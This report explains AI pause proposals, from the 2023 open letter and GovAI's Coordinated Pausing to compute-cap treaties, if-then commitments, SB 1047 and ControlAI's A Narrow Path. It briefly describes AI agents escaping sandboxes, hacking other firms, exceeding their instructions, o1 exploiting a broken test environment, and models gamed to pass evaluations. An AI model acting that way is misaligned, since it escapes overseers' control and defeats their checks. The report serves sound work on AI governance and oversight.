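# Coordinated and government-backed AI pauses: the plans, their preconditions and the companies' responses

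## What a coordinated pause is, and why outside plans do not rely on one company stopping

In a coordinated AI pause, several companies or countries together stop developing AI above a stated level, either for a set time or until they meet a stated condition. Nonprofit groups, academics and forecasters have published plans for one since 2023. They fear that, before adequate safeguards exist, developers will build systems they cannot control, or criminals and hostile states will use such systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The plans target the "frontier" companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

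For three years the idea's supporters were mostly outside those companies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other firms. By the end of the month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing agreement among AI's builders that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could realistically slow down alone.

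### Four ways to stop

In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops regardless of what others do. OpenAI has done this more than once. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. It paused again in September after its agents went beyond what they had been asked to do while searching US government websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume, and no rival had to stop with it.

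A conditional pledge is a promise to pause only if named others pause too. Anthropic came close to making one in *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026. The company wrote that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. This statement is weaker than a promise, and nobody had yet built the verification systems.

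A single government can also order a halt. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls. Those controls applied to finished models. To stop development itself, a government would need something broader, such as a licensing regime that bars anyone from training, running or releasing certain AI systems without a regulator's permission. Even then, its order would not bind developers in other countries.

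The most ambitious arrangement is a halt agreed between governments. In Plan A, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each side declares its computing power under the plan, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers.

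### Pausing and pacing

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026).

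One way to pace AI development is a waiting period, a required delay before a new, stronger model may help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Training can continue during the wait.

People who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree about which of the two to support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the technology has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that bringing the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore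 pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as the US could manage without losing. The main question is how long the safety work will take. A leading country could use part of its lead to do a year or two of work without a treaty, but no lead is long enough for a decade of it.

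### Why stopping alone looks like losing

Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each loses by acting alone. In the example below, two companies, A and B, can each stop or continue. The scores are invented. Higher is better, and A's score comes first.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

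If companies A and B both continue, they race with poor safeguards and score 1 each. Both would rather stop together and score 3 each. But if A stops alone, it loses its customers, its researchers and its influence over how the technology develops, and scores 0, while B takes the whole market and scores 4. Whatever B does, A scores one point more by continuing, and B faces the same choice. So both continue and score 1 when they could have scored 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline.

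Anthropic has given a version of this argument as a reason for changing its own rules. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested by then that no company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

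This argument is convenient for a company that would rather not stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, accept that the problem is real but point out that the change gave up a credible signal. An actual pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have moved others to act. They add that a company which believes only regulation can solve the problem ought to campaign harder for it. The score for stopping alone is not always zero. OpenAI paused to repair failures in its own systems, and a company gains something from such repairs even if its rivals carry on. Given the scores in the table, though, one company is unlikely to pause for long for everybody's benefit.

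A credible conditional pledge changes the incentives. Suppose A pledges to stop for only as long as B does, and can see what B is doing. A no longer risks the 0, because it resumes as soon as B continues. B can no longer get the 4, because if it continues openly, A resumes and both get 1, so B does better by stopping.

B might still cheat in secret. Say A discovers the cheating in time with probability *p*. If A finds out, both race and B gets 1; otherwise B gets 4. B's average score from cheating is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4, or 4 − 3*p*, which falls below the 3 for honest stopping once *p* is greater than one third. Now raise the prize for winning alone from 4 to 10. The average becomes 10 − 9*p*, and A needs better than a 78 percent chance of catching B. The more that companies expect from being first to very powerful AI, the better verification has to be. Verification here means whatever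 the parties use to check that the others are keeping the agreement. (Researchers have built formal models of such choices, with more realistic assumptions.)

With a law, a regulator changes the scores directly. If it reliably fines any company that continues, and the fine costs 2 points, the table becomes:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

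Stopping is now the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. Continuing was worth exactly one extra point, so any penalty is enough if its size multiplied by the chance of enforcement is more than 1. But if B is in a country whose government imposes no fine, A again has to choose between paying a fine and losing to B.

A treaty addresses that gap by making governments the players. Each government binds its own companies, and the table then describes the choice between the two countries. No world regulator can fine them, so the penalty for breaking the treaty has to come from the other parties, who can impose sanctions or resume development themselves. A treaty's incentives are therefore closer to those of a conditional pledge than to those of a domestic law, though each government can use its police and courts to enforce its own side of the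 agreement.

All of these remedies assume that both sides would rather stop together than race. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or who expects to win, may prefer to race. Condon reported that President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and would stay there. A government with that view prefers racing to a mutual halt, and better verification will not change its mind.

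### Why the plans count chips

Developers train an AI model by using computers to run enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Most pause plans target compute.

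Their reasons are practical. Once a dataset or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and inspectors can count them. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, so it needs a large building and a high-capacity power connection. The hardware also comes from only a few firms. According to the 2024 paper, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML made the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market in designing the main type of data-center chip.

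Compute is also easy to put into a rule. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and a run uses 40 percent of that capacity for 90 days, the total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and the time can work out the largest run a site could have completed. Lawmakers can then set a threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, or a compute cap, which nobody may exceed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide ban on training runs past a critical threshold and calls it a "Compute Pause Button".

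The reason to control training, even though the harm comes from use, is that training still requires a big, visible installation. Once a model is finished, a single copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, and thieves can steal the weights and run them out of sight.

However, a cap on training compute does not by itself stop progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. In an example from Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold over some period, for a combined ninefold gain. If compute were frozen, a threefold gain would remain, which is pacing rather than a pause in the terms used above. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that governments must also restrict research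 on algorithms, which is much harder to observe from outside.

The gap grows with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems, though people still largely chose the research directions. If such help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the threefold gain under a frozen cap would become ninefold, and the cap would delay progress much less than its designers intended. Several of the 2026 plans therefore limit AI research itself.

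### Five questions to ask of any plan

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Two further questions are who takes part and what the penalties are for breaking it. All five apply equally to a company's pledge and to a treaty.

1. What triggers the halt? It could be a date, a FLOP threshold, a political decision or a dangerous ability that turns up in testing. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments" that rest on such abilities: if a model could, say, talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay. The trouble is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire an ability like that, which is the argument in *An International Agreement* for setting conservative limits early.

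2. Who must take part? Anthropic's answer is well-resourced developers at or near the frontier in several countries. Finke assumes the NATO states and China. Each developer left out is a possible B in the table, and the number of such developers rises as chips and know-how spread.

3. How do the parties check compliance? Sastry and colleagues stress how visible large data centers are, while Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Both can be right. A satellite can photograph the building, but the picture will not reveal what the chips inside are computing.

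4. What happens to violators? A regulator can fine a company or withdraw its license. Between states, Finke distinguishes ordinary sanctions from a stronger design in which the parties jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can shut it down by withholding its key. Without such keys, he expects great powers to comply mainly for the sake of their reputations.

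5. When does the halt end? The parties can fix a term, wait for experts to agree that development has become safe, or let members withdraw after giving notice. A vague answer puts off governments that fear giving up AI's benefits for good, and an easy exit gives everyone a reason to prepare for the restart.

A plan's preconditions are the things that must be true for it to work. A compute cap works only if dangerous models need large clusters and inspectors can find those clusters. A conditional pledge works only if each company can tell whether its rivals have stopped. A treaty between the United States and China requires both governments to fear the technology more than they fear each other.

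## March 2023 to September 2024: the first calls for a pause and the first designs

The first prominent call for a pause addressed only some of those five questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. Work on less powerful systems could continue. More than 31,000 people signed,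 including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The letter specified when the pause should start, its minimum length and who should take part, which was every important actor. It set no penalties, and Fortune (2023) noted that it did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was also vague, because a model's power is hard to judge before the model exists and OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used for GPT-4.

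Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar complaint in April, telling an audience at MIT that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If that was right, six months without training would have had little effect on OpenAI at first, though its rivals could have used the time to catch up to GPT-4.

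No lab paused. In September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who led the effort, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. He described their executives as locked in a "race to the bottom". This is again a prisoner's dilemma, and an open letter does not change the payoffs.

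The letter may have had more effect on the public debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with making deep fears about AI respectable, and pointed to the safety promises the White House had since obtained from companies and an upcoming British summit. The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which was spreading fast in the same months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had hurt its own cause. He told Axios that its organizers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

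By then the organizers were asking for regulation instead. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called on governments to register large collections of computing power, audit powerful systems and license their release only after the developer had proved them safe. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that leaders needed to be able to steer and halt development, and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Later plans for an off switch start from the same complaint.

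### Coordinated Pausing

The letter's pause would have begun on a date, whatever the models of the day could do. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) released in September 2023, tied the halt to test results instead. Their scheme has five steps:

1. An evaluator tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
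2. If the model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also holds back similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer seals off the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
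5. Everyone resumes once the models reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this stricter than the threshold that set off the pause, so that a model might have to pass harder tests than the ones it failed.

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge two large gaps in their paper. They do not say how dangerous a model must be to warrant a pause, and they do not define a "similar" model. The second gap matters most at step 3, where a company that has failed no test must stop earning money from its work, because its lawyers will argue that its model is not similar.

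The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on restarting | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody; public pressure only | Each developer | Money and prestige may outweigh reputation |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through a contract | Developers together | Antitrust law; a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
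| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Companies may not trust one body with so much power |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | Laws are slow, and companies lobby to weaken them |

Under voluntary pausing, which was close to existing practice in 2023, developers would publish their test results before releasing a model, outsiders would comment, and an outcry might force a halt. Alaga and Schuett regarded this as a stopgap and preferred any of the alternatives.

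In a pausing agreement, the developers would sign a contract. They could also each make the same promise to an industry body. The paper suggested the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that July and which could make pausing a condition of membership. But when a company breaks a contract, courts usually make it pay and seldom force it to do what it promised. The penalty therefore has to exceed what the company expects to gain by continuing, which is a very large sum if the company expects to build the most valuable technology in history.

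They preferred the mutual auditor among the options that seemed achievable soon. Every developer would hire the same auditor, which would apply the same tests to each model and tell the other developers when one failed. In 2023 they could name only one organization able to do the job, ARC Evals, a small nonprofit now called METR. They thought the law should eventually require testing and pausing, because only then would a democratically accountable body take part in the decision.

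Antitrust law is a problem because competitors who agree to stop making a product look like a cartel to a regulator. The European Union's Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. An American court might not accept public safety as a defense. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust lawyers, suggest that each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, or that an auditor could tell the other companies about a failed test so that rivals never speak directly. Congress could also create a narrow exemption. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already shields some companies that cooperate at the government's request, and the government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The antitrust question was still unsettled when company heads began to endorse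 slowing down in 2026.

Even if a court ruled in the scheme's favour, other obstacles would remain. A developer might train its model to pass the tests without making it safe, or release a different version from the one the auditor saw. (OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one that outsiders had tested.) A company in the lead could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. And if developers kept improving their algorithms during a pause, AI could advance suddenly as soon as it ended. Alaga and Schuett were "cautiously optimistic" about all this, but conceded that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

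### What the experts had agreed to

Alaga and Schuett report that, in a survey of 51 experts, 98 percent wanted labs to test their models for dangerous capabilities and 93 percent wanted labs to pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

The original study gives a slightly lower second figure. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 people from AI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023. On pausing, 38 agreed strongly and 9 somewhat, a total of 47 of 51, or 92 percent. Two disagreed. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), lab employees averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, but with such small groups the difference was not statistically significant.

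That is strong support for a lab stopping its own work, but much weaker evidence for step 3, because nobody asked the experts whether a lab should stop when a rival's model fails. The closest items on the list drew the least support. Only 16 of the 38 people who answered thought labs should notify one another before releasing powerful models, the lowest figure for any of the 50 practices, and 59 percent wanted labs to let rivals' researchers examine their models. The researchers also chose whom to invite, mostly from a field they knew. They kept the statements abstract, which they suspect raised agreement. The statement on pausing, for example, was easier to support because respondents could each decide which capabilities were "sufficiently dangerous".

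### A treaty to cap computing power

A contract between American companies would not bind anyone in China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) instead sets out a draft agreement between governments, which borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, a London AI safety company.

The draft would require states to ban the development, possession and use of AI systems, including military ones, above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the "Moratorium Threshold". Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could continue if they showed they were following safety rules such as outside audits. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computing power they need.

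These limits are low. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours, and just one of its chips would pass 10^21 in a month. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the higher limit. The open letter would have allowed GPT-4 and stopped its successors, whereas governments that signed Miotti's treaty would have had to take GPT-4 out of use. The treaty also counts only 32-bit operations. Developers by then did much of their training with 16-bit numbers, so a company could have argued that most of a training run did not count.

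Governments would declare where they kept large numbers of advanced chips and accept checks for secret sites. They would also prepare and regularly rehearse emergency plans, to show that they could stop a training run or withdraw a dangerous model from the market. Miotti expected better algorithms to make dangerous systems easier to build, so the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. A new international agency would take over enforcement and could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

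The agency is the draft's weak point, because the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. Until they succeed, each government polices itself. The draft lists no penalties for a state that breaks the rules. Disputes go to negotiation or other peaceful means, which would not reassure a government that suspected its main rival of cheating. Still, the draft put numbers, emergency drills and a condition for ending the halt into legal language, and several later plans kept all of these.

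### Pause now, or when a test fails?

By the autumn of 2023, people who took the danger equally seriously disagreed about when to stop. An unconditional pause begins on a date or at a fixed level of computing power, as in the open letter and Miotti's treaty. A conditional pause begins when a model shows a dangerous ability, as in Coordinated Pausing. (This is different from a conditional pledge, which depends on what rivals do.)

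Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for pausing only once a model fails a safety test. He reasoned that researchers learn more from studying a powerful model than a weak one, so a later pause would be more useful to them. It might also last longer, since clear evidence of danger would strengthen the political will to maintain it. He also thought far more people would accept a rule against building very dangerous systems than a rule against building anything better than GPT-4, partly because it wouldn't require companies to give up anything they already do. He granted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game, but he opposed public campaigns for one because he feared that companies under pressure would do the safety work that looked good instead of the work that mattered.

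Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had been helping companies write safety policies, wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. He put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals at more than 10 percent if developers built such systems soon. His ideal pause would have covered general improvements in AI, the algorithms behind them and production of the chips best suited to large training runs, and a regulator would have enforced it worldwide.

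He worried about a partial pause. One country might stop while its researchers moved to another. A government might ban large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, creating an "overhang" of stored-up progress that would cause a surge when the ban ended. Or the rules might be so loose that cautious people obeyed them while everyone else carried on. He thought that an American law with broad public support would probably do good even without a treaty, but that a badly enforced presidential order, which the next president could cancel, would do harm. He had low confidence in both judgments. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are relevant because the compromise he settled on was for companies to write their own conditions for pausing.

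Supporters of an earlier halt replied that there would not be enough time. Governments take years to negotiate a treaty, and if they start only after a model fails a test, developers may build several stronger models before anyone signs.

Much therefore depends on whether tests can give enough warning, and in 2023 they could give little. Alaga and Schuett knew of ready-to-use tests for only one of the dangers they listed, a model's tendency to seek power. An unconditional pause does not need such tests, but it needs enough people to accept large sacrifices before there is clear evidence of danger, and the response to the open letter had just shown how few companies would. A conditional pause is easier to agree to, but the tests, inspectors and legal powers must be in place beforehand; otherwise people would argue over a failed test instead of halting development.

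### If-then commitments and company promises

Karnofsky's compromise became known as the if-then commitment, and he set it out in the 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer. He makes the example of the novice and the weapon precise by defining a "tripwire", which an AI model crosses if it could coach a novice with a college education, $50,000 and six months to spare to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only where even determined users cannot get such advice from it, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

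No one can test for this directly, because the experiment would involve making the weapon. Evaluators use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology that an expert could answer. If a model does badly on these, it is probably far from the tripwire. If it does well, the result is ambiguous, since answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a margin by acting before the model reaches the tripwire. Tripwires are politically attractive because they can appeal to people who disagree about when the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks it is near expects real protection soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay only for some testing.

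By then, three leading companies had written policies of this kind, though their promises to pause were not equally firm. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing both development and release whenever necessary to keep its safety commitments. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 sorted risks into four levels. With safeguards in place, the company would release only models rated "medium" or below and continue developing only those rated "high" or below. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 was more flexible. If a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put its work on hold "or implement additional protocols".

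In all three cases, the company that made the promise also chose the tests and interpreted the results. Karnofsky wrote that no one should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also suggested that early policies could include an escape clause in case a competitor without such a policy was close to building something more capable. Such a clause makes the policy more like a conditional pledge, but the company alone decides whether the condition has been met. Companies have since rewritten many of these early pause clauses.

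In May 2024 the idea spread to sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

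On paper, this was a promise to stop from most of the major companies, including a Chinese one, but it had no legal force. Each company was to set its own threshold, with "input from trusted actors", including governments, and there was no inspector and no penalty. No company had to stop because another company's model had crossed a threshold, so each of the sixteen firms had in effect promised a unilateral pause.

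### Licensing and SB 1047

A year earlier, the companies had seemed open to much stronger measures. Altman told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a certain level of capability, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Because the proposal covered development as well as release, a regulator could have used it to stop a training run. Altman preferred to define the threshold by a model's capabilities rather than its computing power, but he was reluctant to name the capabilities that worried him when Senator Jon Ossoff asked.

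The senators liked the idea. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Democrats and the Republican Lindsey Graham backed a federal agency for AI, and some at the hearing wanted an international one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that the licensing proposal was not "ready for prime time". Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but required nothing specific of his company. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticized.

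Congress passed no licensing law, and the first serious test of the companies' support for binding rules came in California. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It did not require a license, but before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

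OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that rules on national security belonged with the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after Wiener accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI could call its position consistent, since Altman had asked for federal rules and this was a state law. But the bill demanded less than he had suggested to the Senate, because it didn't require companies to get official approval before training or releasing a model.

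The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing about competition with China, where he now asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*).

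## October 2024 to spring 2025: A Narrow Path and other plans for licences and compute limits

Within a week of Newsom's veto, the nonprofit ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that went much further than SB 1047. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had drafted the 2023 treaty on computing power. *A Narrow Path* proposes laws and institutions that, if implemented correctly, should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. It would ban superintelligence unconditionally and require licenses for powerful systems below that level.

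Miotti had co-written an earlier version, *Taking control* (2023), which recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP and a multinational institution to enforce it. Developers working just below the cap would have had to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The 2024 plan keeps all three ideas but relies less on the cap, because developers had found ways to improve models without more training compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, for example, got better answers by doing more computation on each question.

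The plan has three phases:

- **Phase 0, safety.** Countries immediately pass laws that stop the development of AI nobody can control.
- **Phase 1, stability.** International institutions keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between countries or secret projects.
- **Phase 2, flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, then use that knowledge to build very capable AI that stays under human control.

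Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called the number a "forcing function" because it made the planners ask whether their measures would hold for that long. He also said that governments are slow to build institutions, that large projects usually overrun, and that he knew people who thought 20 years was too short. Work on less dangerous AI would continue, and he expected such AI to automate most labor even without superintelligence.

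Miotti's case for cooperation rests on his belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it and die along with everyone else. In the table at the start of this report, a company that continues alone scores 4. If he is right, that score should be 0 or worse, and nobody has a reason to cheat. But a government that expects to control what it builds will still expect a 4, and the inspections and rewards in Phase 1 are mostly for governments like that.

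### What Phase 0 would prohibit

Four rules would apply to every developer, including those whose models are too small to need a license.

**No superintelligence.** This rule would bar AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks. Nobody can measure general intelligence directly, so regulators would use training compute as a rough substitute. Miotti also wanted them to test AI systems on the same jobs that remote workers do. A model that outperformed the workers would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, so the rule would also cover developers who reached that level through better algorithms.

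**No AIs improving AIs.** Without this rule, a model could help its developer get past every other limit faster than any regulator could follow. ControlAI applied the rule to "found systems", AI that developers produce through mathematical optimization instead of writing it by hand, so that it wouldn't cover ordinary software. Miotti's clear example of a violation was GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5. The rule would allow an AI to transcribe a research meeting or help design chips.

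In *Critique of The Narrow Path*, the blogger starship006 (2024) thought this rule would be either far too strict to enforce or too weak to matter. The plan forbids AI from playing "a major role" in improving AI but lets it write "trivial functions", and many programmers already had an AI write the first version of their code and then edited it. One reader told ControlAI that "found systems" covers nearly every useful AI, including ChatGPT. The rule would be much more disruptive now. Anthropic's Claude was writing most of the company's merged code by June 2026, so a strict version would forbid the way leading companies work. AI's larger role in AI development also makes the rule more important.

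**No breaking out.** Under the plan, a model must not be able to escape the computing environment its developer puts it in. A developer that finds this ability must remove it, constrain it or give up the model. When OpenAI tested o1, it gave the model a hacking exercise that was accidentally broken. The model gained access to the machine running the exercise, started a new copy of the challenge and solved that instead. Companies have their own reasons to prevent escapes, but Miotti pointed out that a model with more access is also more useful to its owner, at least in the short term. The escape that led OpenAI to slow its training in 2026 suggests that companies' self-interest is not enough to prevent escapes.

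**No unbounded AIs.** Before running a system, its developer would have to be able to show what it will not do. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, and Miotti wanted something similar for AI. Showing this is easy for a program that only reads cancer scans. For a general model, the developer would need a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model will not use any of the abilities that worry the regulator. For chemistry, the developer could show that the training data contained none and that the model had not worked any out for itself.

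This last rule might stop more development than the ban on superintelligence. Miotti believed developers could in principle set such bounds on a general system, but conceded that nobody had. He also said people were still discovering new abilities in models a year after testing. A regulator that applied the rule literally would have had to refuse the leading chatbots of 2024.

### One training run under the licensing rules

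ControlAI's brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out the details of the licences and proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators. Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the upper limit in Miotti's draft treaty. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if their equipment could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which takes about 100 of the chips in the earlier examples. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence.

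Training a model on 50,000 of those chips for 60 days, at 40 percent of their capacity, would take about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

1. The data center needs a compute license, because its equipment is 500 times over the limit. It has to keep track of its chips and check who its customers are, so the company cannot rent the chips anonymously.

2. The company applies for a training license. It submits a plan for managing the risks that matches the promises companies made in Seoul, including how it will shut the model down if the danger becomes unacceptable.

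3. The company presents its safety case. Say the regulator is worried about biological weapons. The company has to explain why the model will not help anyone make one, and if its argument fails, it may not go ahead.

4. Training begins. Halfway through, the model breaks out of a test environment. The company must fix this or abandon the model, and if it carries on regardless, the regulator can cancel its license, delete the model and prosecute.

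5. The company fixes the problem, finishes training and tests the model against remote workers. The model does worse than they do, so it stays below the limit on general ability.

6. A hospital software firm wants to use the model to summarize patient records. It applies for an application license and gets automatic approval, because its product adds no significant new ability. If it had retrained the model to do much more, the regulator would have looked again.

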